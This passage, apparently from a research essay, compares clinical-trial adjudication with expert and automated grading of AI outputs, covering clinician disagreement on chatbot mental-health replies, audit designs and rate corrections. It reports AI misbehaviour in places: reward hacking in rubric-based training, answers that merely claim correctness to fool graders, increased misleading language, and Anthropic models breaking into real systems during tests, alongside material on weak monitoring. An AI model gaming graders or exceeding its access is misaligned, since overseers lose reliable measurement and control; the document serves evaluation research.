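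Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, slightly less often than HealthBench's physicians agreed on their criteria. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if the verdicts were split evenly between "desirable" and "undesirable", and between 0.31 and 0.45 if they were split 70/30 in either direction.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found much worse agreement. They wrote messages from imaginary users with conditions ranging from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to psychosis, and collected 360 answers from four language models. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising on examples. Each then rated every answer on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

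The table gives the intraclass correlation, the relative of kappa used in the colitis trials. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor.

| Quality | One psychiatrist's rating | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
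| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The two harm figures probably exaggerate the problem. A 5 meant no foreseeable harm, and the psychiatrist who was strictest overall averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. When most answers score near the top, the narrow range lowers the correlation, as it did for patients entering the mesalamine trial. Jafari and colleagues misread these two averages as a sign that this psychiatrist saw more danger than the others, but higher scores on their rubric mean less danger.

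They also report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On a five-point scale, individual ratings differed from the psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Answers about hallucinations drew slightly more disagreement than those about suicide (0.602 against 0.598). The psychiatrists disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics, but the gap between suicide and ADHD was only about a seventh of a point (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26).

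### How the psychiatrists explained their ratings

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes after the rating. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was lenient about anything that couldn't. Expert B cared most whether the person would seek help afterward, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure if it made them close the chat. Expert C stressed that an answer suited to one culture might be wrong for another, and was the strictest overall.

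The experts disagreed most on boundaries, meaning how clearly the answer explained the limits of an AI system. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and gave high marks only to those that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues treat this as a conflict of values, but the rubric also made the disagreement possible. An answer scored 2 if it had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care. An answer that recommended a doctor but didn't identify itself as an AI fit neither description. If graders had recorded separately whether the answer identified itself as an AI and whether it recommended professional care, A and C would probably have agreed on both, though they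 would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues describe as worse than chance. A constant difference in strictness can produce a value this low, even if the psychiatrists didn't rank the answers in opposite orders. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is about −1, although neither has ranked any answer above another. A constant difference in strictness also wouldn't change the ranking of the four models here, because all three psychiatrists rated every answer.

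Expert B said raters also disagree because they have to picture the person receiving the answer, and "I might imagine a different person than you do". Careful raters who share a clinical philosophy could still disagree for this reason. A fuller description of the user might remove such disagreements, much as better records might have brought RECORD's two committees closer together.

### Error or principle

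Jafari and colleagues favour the explanation that experienced psychiatrists hold different but defensible views of good care, and that an average of their ratings represents none of them. When psychiatrist A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the average is 3, the rubric's score for a slightly bossy answer with a partial disclaimer, although neither psychiatrist judged the answer that way. If the disagreement came instead from mistakes, oversights and different interpretations of vague instructions, better definitions and more training would reduce it, and averaging would cancel much of what remained.

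The choice between these readings can change a headline result. Suppose clinicians judge 50% of an old model's replies undesirable and 29% of a new model's, a reduction of 42%. If each clinician is wrong 15% of the time, at random and in both directions, two clinicians will agree on about 75% of replies, close to OpenAI's figures. The formula from the colitis trials then implies that the true rate fell from 50% to 20%, a reduction of 60%. But if the clinicians made no mistakes and hold different standards, the 29% needs no correction, because it is the average share of replies that a clinician on the panel finds undesirable.

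Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration or adjudication would help. They argue that their psychiatrists had already trained together, and that longer discussion might produce conformity rather than independent judgement. Adjudication would also require someone to abandon a clinical philosophy, and it assumes a correct answer that may not exist.

The worry about conformity is reasonable, but adjudicators don't have to agree on what is true. PURSUIT's committee followed the protocol's definition of a heart attack even where many doctors would not have. A psychiatrist can likewise apply a rule about disclaimers without agreeing with it.

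Somebody still has to choose the rule, and Jafari and colleagues are right that the choice affects some users more than others. Strict disclaimers may put off people with no other support, while lax ones may lead users to mistake a chatbot for a professional. A written standard can make the grades consistent, but whoever writes it has to settle the argument about values.

### What happened after more training

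The largest reported improvement comes from VERA-MH, the mental health company Spring Health's automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Clinicians rated simulated conversations to provide a standard for the automated grader. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early round of ratings, and *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one.

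| | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 15 | 6 |
| Rated conversations | 75 | 90 |
| Training | Limited | Training and calibration, with feedback between batches |
| Rubric | Response options hard to tell apart | Form with 30 specific items and instructions |
| Pairs of ratings that differed | 57% | 17% |

Bentley and colleagues say that clinicians still disagreed 25% of the time in the later round, counting every case in which at least one of three raters dissented. In their published counts, 229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings differed, or 17%, which is the figure comparable with the 57% in the early round. Clinicians in the early round agreed 43% of the time, hardly better than the 40% or so expected if they had used each rating just as often but at random. In the later round, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77.

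This is strong evidence that much of the early disagreement was avoidable, but not that training removed it, because the raters, rubric, form and conversations all changed together. The six later raters worked for Spring Health, four of them as team leads, so they may already have shared a way of working. Feedback between batches didn't raise agreement further. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations and 0.77 after all 90.

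The remaining disagreements could be serious. In 27.5% of the differing pairs, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". Under the rubric, a single harmful item decides the rating, so one clinician may have reached the opposite extreme by noticing something the other missed. The pattern of dissent also suggests error. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation, and the psychologist was the lone dissenter in only 7 of 113 two-to-one splits. If all three had been equally likely to dissent, the number would have been about 38. A clash of philosophies between the professions should have left the psychologist outvoted more often.

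### Questions that stay difficult

In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians practised on five transcripts and received individual feedback. They then gave the same answer 89.4% of the time to narrow questions about what a chatbot had done. Part of this agreement comes from easy items, such as the questions about clinical judgement, where clinicians agreed 98.2% of the time and the models averaged 99.8 out of 100.

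The same clinicians agreed only 65.7% of the time on the severity of the simulated patient's suicide risk. Most severity disagreements across the different kinds of risk were between neighbouring levels, especially "high" and "imminent". In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians assigned 112 written psychiatric cases to one of four levels of urgency and agreed 63.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. They were judging patients rather than chatbots, so some of the disagreement about chatbot replies probably comes from disagreement about how much danger the person is in.

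Narrow questions also seem to help outside psychiatry. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), scores on specific behaviours were more reproducible than several broad ratings, such as how well the doctor or AI had explained things.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for the view that values matter even after calibration. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 simulated conversations between teenagers and chatbots in two rounds, with three clinicians per conversation, and alpha was 0.55. The paper reports that calibration sessions brought the ratings closer, but it doesn't give separate figures for each round. The clinicians kept disagreeing about how far a chatbot should probe for danger when its questions might introduce new worries. The paper attributes the remaining disagreement to values and assumptions. But most of that disagreement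 was about whether a criterion applied to the conversation, and the rubric was revised afterwards, so unclear definitions probably contributed too.

In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two trainee clinical psychologists marked which safety rules applied to each of 94 messages. In a pilot of 19 messages, they agreed on whether the reply needed a crisis line for 15 (kappa 0.51). One difficulty was whether "self-harm" included self-injury without suicidal intent. One of the trainees wrote a rule that included it but excluded disordered eating. Later graders can follow that rule, though a different clinician might have defined the term differently.

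Under a rule agreed beforehand, the more experienced clinician's verdict became the final one for 52 of the 94 messages. Lyu and colleagues then recalculated their results using the other clinician's verdicts. The largest change was 9.8 percentage points, and no conclusion changed direction. This check takes little work and shows whether a disagreement affects the results, whatever its cause.

### Evidence that could separate error from principle

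The simplest way to distinguish momentary error from stable differences between clinicians is to have them grade some of the same replies again a few weeks later. If two clinicians agree 75% of the time and all their disagreement is momentary error, each should match their own earlier verdicts only about 75% of the time. If each matches their own verdicts 95% of the time, most of the disagreement reflects stable differences between them. Jafari and colleagues can't make this comparison because, as they acknowledge, their psychiatrists rated each answer only once.

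Two clinicians may differ consistently because one of them keeps misreading the rubric. To check, researchers could ask clinicians what the reply did before asking how good it was. If the two disagree about whether the reply included a crisis line, one of them has made a mistake. If they agree that it didn't, and agree on the patient's level of risk, but disagree about whether the omission was acceptable, they disagree on principle.

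To measure the effect of training, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to a short or a long course and have everyone grade the same conversations. They could also train two panels separately to test whether training only teaches clinicians to conform. If agreement rises within each panel but not between them, each panel has learned its own convention.

Testing the claim about clinical philosophies would take many more than three psychiatrists. With only one person for each philosophy, researchers can't tell a school of thought from a personal habit. People who explain their ratings afterwards may also see more coherence in them than there was. Jafari and colleagues recommend that clinicians declare their approach before they start grading. With enough clinicians, researchers could then check whether the declared approach predicts the grades.

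Some disagreements between experts are about predictions, even when they look like differences of principle. Expert B believes that a cold reply drives people away from help. A grader can't tell from the text whether this is true, just as adjudicators often can't tell from the records whether a drug caused an adverse event. A randomised trial could compare a warmer reply with a more cautious one and count how many people in each group went on to contact a professional. Giving people in crisis a reply that clinicians agree is dangerous would be unethical, but a trial could compare two replies that each have serious clinical support.

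## Adjudication practices that carry over to grading AI outputs

Trials adopted most of their adjudication procedures by custom, so a practice's use in trials is not enough reason for AI evaluators to copy it. The table ranks eight practices by how much evidence supports them relative to their cost, from highest to lowest. The hours are for an evaluation of 1,000 AI outputs at one hour per judgement.

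| Rank | Practice | Support | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charter fixed in advance | Strong: the counting rule moved the results of PURSUIT and PARAGON-HF | A few days of writing |
| 2 | Complete dossiers | Strong: assessors split most where information was missing | Low, if staff save the records at the time |
| 3 | Audit sample | Strong: the correction follows from arithmetic if the sample is random | Saves about 1,740 hours |
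| 4 | Independent first judgements | Fair: mostly models and indirect comparisons | None, once there are two readers |
| 5 | Known items | Fair: they revealed noise or strictness in METR's study | 60 hours for 30 items read twice |
| 6 | Release of item-level decisions | Fair: it exposed errors, but nobody has shown that it improves grading | Low, unless the items must stay secret |
| 7 | Graders not chosen by the party being judged | Weak: plausible, with little evidence of its effect | Varies |
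| 8 | Third reader on disagreement | Good for single verdicts, weak for averages | 250 hours |

### Fixing the rules and keeping the records

The choice of which count to use changed how strong the evidence looked in PURSUIT and whether PARAGON-HF succeeded. AI developers have similar freedom. OpenAI counts ties in GDPval as successes, while Epoch AI by default does not, and a grader who can't verify a claim may pass or fail it. A grading charter should settle such questions, including how grades will be combined, before anyone sees a score.

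The evidence that a charter also makes graders agree is less clear. Spring Health's clinicians agreed far more often after the rating form was rewritten, but the raters and their training changed too. Organisers can't foresee everything a model will produce, so they can try the rubric on a pilot set, revise it, and leave the pilot outputs out of the final score. The Japanese physicians who adapted HealthBench instead revised criteria while grading the replies that counted towards the final score.

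Missing records caused problems in nearly every case. RECORD's two committees and HealthBench's physicians disagreed most where information was missing, and METR's maintainers had to judge code without running their projects' usual checks. In trials, filling these gaps later is expensive, and Duke's late requests to hospitals mostly brought nothing new. An AI developer can avoid them at almost no cost by saving the prompt, the attached files, the model version, the log of every tool the model used and the output as a user would see it when the test is run.

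Someone still has to find the right records for experts to review. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed them only in August, while assembling files to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, much as PURSUIT's computer program picked out patients for its physicians. The review found no further incidents of similar severity. Staff discovered the omission because they were preparing files for an outsider, which is some support for the "policing effect" that Godolphin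 and colleagues describe in trials.

### How many readers, and what they see first

Graders should record a verdict before they see anyone else's. In ADVANCE and POINT the adjudicators knew the investigator's diagnosis, and the physicians at Apple rated labels that a model had already chosen. Seeing an earlier verdict makes agreement easier to reach, so the agreement is harder to interpret. None of these studies randomly assigned assessors to see or not see an earlier verdict, so the size of the effect is unknown. But hiding the earlier verdict has no downside, and graders can still discuss the case afterwards. The radiologists who discussed chest X-rays improved most on fractures, which some of them had overlooked.

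A third reader is harder to justify when the aim is an average score. In the colitis model, extra readers help little when they tend to make the same mistakes. Where graders hold different standards, as the three psychiatrists may have, a majority verdict hides a disagreement that people using the evaluation would want to know about. A third reading is worthwhile when somebody will act on the individual verdict, for example by adding it to an answer key or using it to train an automated grader.

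### Checking the graders as well as the automated grader

An audit sample can't replace a set of known items, which tests the experts themselves. The audit compares an automated grader with the experts and treats the experts as correct. If the experts are too lenient, the corrected score will be too high by the same amount, and the confidence interval won't show it.

Sets of items used to check graders should include bad items as well as good ones, because a set with only good items, like METR's, can't show how often graders accept faulty work.

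Items with a known correct grade are harder to find in fields without settled answers. Researchers could plant a reply that gives a suicidal user a disconnected crisis line number, or one that misstates what the user wrote. Every clinician should catch these errors. But such items measure attention, and a panel that catches all of them may still disagree about how warm a reply should be.

### Who chooses the graders, and who controls the evidence

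Nobody has measured how much a score changes when the company being judged picks its own graders. AstraZeneca approved the members of PLATO's committee, and critics still can't show that this affected a verdict. OpenAI recruited GDPval's graders, who gave a competitor's model the best score in the original paper.

Companies have started to accept that evaluators should be independent of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. It requires outside evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the writer SE Gyges argues that this isn't enough, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre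 with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

METR's ties to Anthropic are real, but they haven't kept it from criticising the company. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a company that can end the arrangement can also decide what the reviewers see. In the PLATO trial, too, the people who prepared the dossiers may have had more influence than the adjudicators.

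METR's October 2026 review shows how much the choice of evidence can affect a reviewer's conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by acting on aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

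The private evidence didn't change the overall verdict, but it weakened one of the reasons for it. A verdict that rests on the models' limited capabilities no longer holds once they improve, while good monitoring might have kept the risk low for longer. A reader of the public report could therefore have agreed with the conclusion and still misjudged how long it would hold. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions, but readers still can't examine the withheld examples.

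In November Anthropic used its right to redact far more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference between the public and private evidence. The public Risk Report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions could be accurate, but a reader of the public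 one would think the company was further from the threshold than its own staff did.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

Graders could copy a safeguard in METR's agreement with Anthropic, which allows METR to disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In November, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. PLATO's critics had no such list, so they could count the verdicts the committee changed but couldn't tell which hospital records those changes were based on.

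Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. For graded outputs, the obvious remedy is to release every verdict with a code for the item, the grader and the model. Releasing the items too would let outsiders check the verdicts, but developers might train on those items, as OpenAI fears has happened with SWE-bench Verified. Some answers about weapons should also never be public. An independent body could hold the withheld items and regrade a random sample on request.

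### What a report on human grading should state

A reader can judge a set of grades only if the report explains how the graders worked. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, each worth one point if a report satisfies it, half a point if it does so partially and nothing otherwise. These are the ones on grading:

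| Subject | Minimum, for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Qualifications and institution | How many there were and how the evaluators recruited them |
| Grading process | The instructions or rubric, and whether grading was blind | Graders per item, and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement | Whether it was high | A statistic such as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
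| Automated grader | Which model it was | Any modifications |
| Automated process | The rubric and instructions | An example prompt, and how repeated grades were combined |
| Check on the automated grader | Whether anyone compared it with experts or another grader | A measure of agreement, and whether the check covered all items or some |

McCaslin and colleagues note that other fields call expert graders adjudicators, and they recommend the literature on adjudication as a guide. Most of what they ask for can be stated in a few sentences, and a clinical trial's adjudication charter would contain nearly all of it.

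STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could have two of its own employees grade without blinding, disclose this, and lose no points for it. A report can also earn full credit for an automated grader that nobody checked, if it briefly explains why nobody did.

The sample texts that accompany the criteria show two further gaps. In one text, three graders discuss every question on which they differ, and the evaluators drop the 7% of responses on which the graders can't reach consensus. A trial can't drop a patient because the adjudicators disagree. If a model passes 61% of the remaining responses, its pass rate over all of them could be from 57% to 64%, depending on how many of the dropped ones would have passed. The evaluators should report that range.

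In another sample text, experts regrade a random 10% of responses, and their grades correlate at about 0.8 with the automated grader's. A correlation can't reveal leniency, because a grader that gave every response ten points more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. GPT-5.1's grades on the Chinese test likewise combined good agreement with much lower scores. Reports should therefore also give the average difference between the automated grader's scores and the experts', which the correction requires. Adding the experts' results on known items would show whether their grades should be the standard.

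STREAM dates from 2025, when McCaslin and colleagues found that model reports often omitted basic details of method. Their paper can't show whether reports from 2026 are better, but one example from that year is discouraging. OpenAI didn't state who or what had graded the GDPval results when it announced GPT-5.5, so readers can't tell which of STREAM's grading criteria apply. This example doesn't measure general compliance, because the announcement isn't a full model report and GDPval has nothing to do with weapons. Measuring compliance would require scoring the 2026 model reports on each criterion, preferably with two independent readers.

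### A design for 1,000 outputs

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's outputs experts would pass, and has 1,000 outputs that take an hour each to judge. An automated grader has already graded all of them. The developer can have experts grade all 1,000, or have them grade a random 200 and use the result to correct the automated grades. Either way, two experts grade each of these outputs independently, and a third decides the 25% on which they disagree.

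| | Experts read all 1,000 | Experts audit 200 |
|---|---|---|
| First two readings | 2,000 hours | 400 hours |
| Third reading | 250 hours | 50 hours |
| 30 known items, read twice | – | 60 hours |
| Total | 2,250 hours | 510 hours |
| Cost at $47 an hour | about $106,000 | about $24,000 |
| 95% margin on the pass rate | ±3.0 points | ±5.6 points |
| Gap needed between two models | 4.3 points | 7.9 points |

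The hourly cost is the wage implied by GDPval's figures. The last row is the smallest difference between two models that would be statistically significant if the developer evaluated each of them this way.

The margins use the error rates from the earlier example of an automated grader, which passed 70% of outputs when experts would have passed 61%. There the audit sample was separate from the 1,000 outputs. Here it is part of them, which changes the formula slightly:

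standard error = √(variance of expert verdicts / 1,000 + variance of (expert − cheap) × (1/200 − 1/1,000))

= √(0.238 / 1,000 + 0.142 × 0.004) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

Having experts read all 1,000 outputs would remove only the second term, leaving 1.5 points, because those outputs are still a sample of what the model might produce. Compared with reading everything, the audit costs less than a quarter as much but nearly doubles the margin of error. If the automated grader were useless, the 200 expert verdicts alone would give a margin of 6.8 points.

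The 30 known items give only a rough check. If half are good and half are bad, the experts judge each kind 30 times, and an error rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a panel that passes everything, but not to correct the score precisely. The design that takes more hours should include the known items too, which would add another 60 hours.

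Whether the extra precision is worth about $80,000 depends on the pass rate the developer requires. The audit gives a corrected pass rate of 61%, with an interval from about 55% to 67%, so a developer that requires at least 50% can go ahead on the audit alone. If the requirement is 57%, the audit isn't precise enough to show whether it is met, but a full reading with the same result would be.

Rare but serious faults are a better reason to read everything. If 10 of the 1,000 outputs contain a dangerous error, the audit sample will include two of them on average, and about one time in nine it will include none. Two experts who read every output will read all ten, although they may still miss some of the errors.

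Comparisons between subject areas also need more readings. With ten medical specialties of 100 outputs each, the audit covers 20 outputs per specialty, and the margin of error on each pass rate is about 18 points, versus 10 for the full reading. The full reading also produces an expert verdict on every output, which the developer would need for a public answer key or to defend disputed results case by case.

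For a plain comparison of two models, having 2,250 different outputs each read by one expert may be a better use of 2,250 hours than either design. If two readers differ on 25% of outputs and their errors are unrelated, each is wrong about 15% of the time. After allowing for those errors, the standard error of each model's score would be about 1.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the full reading of 1,000, so the single readings would distinguish the models slightly better. This works only if suitable prompts are plentiful, and some outputs would still need a second reading to show how often the experts disagree.

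A developer that doesn't know which design it needs can start with the audit. Reading the other 800 outputs later takes another 1,800 hours, which brings the total to 2,310 hours. That is 60 hours more than doing the full reading from the start, and the difference is the time spent on the known items. The charter should state in advance what result would trigger the full reading. It should also set a slightly stricter threshold for success, as PARAGON-HF did for its interim look, because checking the score twice gives the developer two chances to pass by luck.

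## Where the comparison with clinical trials fails

Adjudication committees work on trials that compare two randomly assigned groups of patients, whose treatments stay the same until the trial ends. Many AI evaluations have no comparison group, and developers use graders' verdicts to change the model. Adjudication practices still help, but some of these differences require remedies that trials have rarely needed.

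### Counting a rare behaviour

A safety evaluation often reports a single rate, such as how often a model encourages a user's delusion. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and graders catch 90% of the cases but also flag 5% of the harmless conversations. By the formula from the colitis trials,

observed rate = 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585, or 5.85%

Out of 10,000 conversations, the graders flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The reported rate is almost six times too high, even though the graders are right about 95% of conversations. The same graders would do better with a more common behaviour:

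| True rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 90% |
| 60% | 56% | 96% |

As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains, imperfect graders overstate low rates and understate high ones. The errors cancel when the true rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, here 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or a third. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on skills for AI agents, happened to be near the point where errors cancel. It found flaws in 26.1% of the skills, and correcting for its classifier's mistakes raised the figure only to 26.5%.

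For rare behaviours, false positives matter far more than missed cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. OpenAI's initial estimate is that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the system wrongly flagged about one in 2,900 unaffected users, half of that figure would be false. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for rare diseases.

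Grading errors distort a comparison of two rates less than they distort a single rate, provided the error rates are the same on both sides. If retraining halves the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the observed rate falls from 5.85% to 5.43%. The measured difference is 15% too small but in the right direction. The ratio is much more misleading, because it makes the behaviour look only 7% less common.

Trials can have this trouble when they count rare harms, but they avoid much of it by sending committees only the suspected cases.

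Errors that shrink a measured difference don't always make a result more cautious. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on AI in drug discovery, warns that uncorrected errors can make it too easy to rule out a difference of a given size. RECORD had this weakness as a non-inferiority trial, and an evaluation meant to show that a new model is not appreciably worse than the old one would have it too.

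### What helps with rare behaviours

The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true rate in the example, since (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 1%. But it needs a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. If the evaluators measured the 5% on 200 harmless conversations, its margin of error would be about three points, and the corrected rate could be anything from zero to 4.4%. They would need roughly 10,000 conversations known to be harmless to get the corrected rate to within half a point.

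Few studies have validation sets that large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected its automated classifier using 94 negative examples, of which the classifier got 91 right. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%, a range too wide for measuring a behaviour with a true rate of 1%.

A better remedy is to have experts read everything the first graders flagged, which in the example is 585 conversations instead of 10,000. If the experts have the same error rates and their mistakes are unrelated to the first graders', they will confirm 81 of the 90 real cases and about 25 of the 495 false ones, for a rate of 1.06%. This is close to the true rate partly by luck, because the remaining false positives roughly offset the missed cases. The gain would be smaller if both sets of graders found the same harmless conversations suspicious.

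The second reading can't recover the ten bad conversations that the first graders missed. Checking a random 200 of the 9,415 unflagged conversations would also miss all ten about 80% of the time.

When graders miss most cases, the reported rate can be far too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated grader that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in AI agents handling transactions. If a grader caught a fifth of faulty conversations, raised no false alarms and flagged 10% of all conversations, the true rate would be around 50%. The paper concludes that a reported rate near zero is uninformative. This is right if nobody knows how often the grader catches the fault in question. But if the grader reliably caught a fifth of cases, zero flags in 500 conversations would make a true rate above 3% unlikely.

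### Comparing two models

Evaluators can compare two models on the same prompts, which balances the difficulty of the cases better than randomising patients does. But the models' outputs differ in style and in the mistakes they contain, so graders may make more errors on one model's outputs than on the other's.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an extreme example, using biology questions with known answers. One small model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, but an automated grader put it 12.7 points behind. The grader could barely tell that model's right answers from its wrong ones. Applying one set of error rates to both models widened that gap to 33 points. A correction based on separate audit samples put the better model ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

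Even separate audit samples may not be enough to compare two models if the grader is barely better than chance on one of them. The evaluators should then have experts grade the whole comparison or report that they can't rank the models.

### Training models on the grades

Developers train models on human and automated grades, and this can teach a model to produce bad answers that graders mistakenly pass, whereas a drug doesn't change in response to an adjudication committee's decisions. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and a grader passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so the model scores 50%. If training leads the model to write bad answers of a kind that the grader passes 40% of the time, the score rises to 65% without any improvement in quality, and the error rates from an audit before training no longer apply.

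Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had a panel of three much stronger models regrade the answers. The training grader's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The researchers regularly checked which rubric criteria the training grader had just begun to credit. The share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Often the training grader credited an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

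A stronger training grader reduced this share to between 15 and 21% in medicine, with no upward trend. But the rubric was still a problem. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when it judged the answers with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged them without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out.

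The panel consisted of models rather than clinicians, and the researchers ran each training setup only once, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Other studies point the same way, however:

- Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some component scores systematically fell as the total rubric score rose.
- *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that an automated grader could give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric.
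- In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured, including unverified claims.

Training on grades can still produce real improvement. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the original model as the grader. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores began to diverge from a stronger grader's, so the researchers kept the version from step 100. They had 25 machine-learning experts compare its plans with the original model's. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, although they found them less feasible and slightly less clear.

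The best available answer to this problem is to stop training when scores from an outside grader stop improving, then test the result with people whose grades played no part in the training. That test took 225 hours of expert time for 100 research goals. Goel and colleagues point out that no stronger automated grader exists for the most capable models, so experts would also have to do the checking during training. If developers keep choosing the version that one panel likes best, they will gradually fit the model to that panel's habits too, so the final test needs a fresh panel.

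Changing the rubric may also help. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random during training, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more penalties for specific faults. Using human grades instead of automated ones doesn't remove the problem. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found most major papers on training from human feedback don't report how much the people giving the feedback agreed with each other.

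People in trials adapt to the rules, as doctors in the mesalamine trial may have done when they raised patients' scores to enroll them. But a drug has the same effect however the committee defines an endpoint.

### When the verdict comes too late

Trials often follow patients for years, so a slow committee rarely matters much. PLATO's adjudicators fell nearly 10,000 events behind, but the drug being tested, ticagrelor, did not change before they caught up. ChatGPT can change while experts are still grading its outputs. OpenAI's report of October 27, 2025 on mental-health conversations compared its updated default model with one released on August 15, about ten weeks earlier. Ten experts working 20 hours a week would need about 11 weeks for the full reading of 1,000 outputs described above, and two and a half weeks for the audit.

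A model can also become unavailable before a study begins. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of persuasion, used GPT-4.1 instead of the planned GPT-4.5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available through OpenAI's API.

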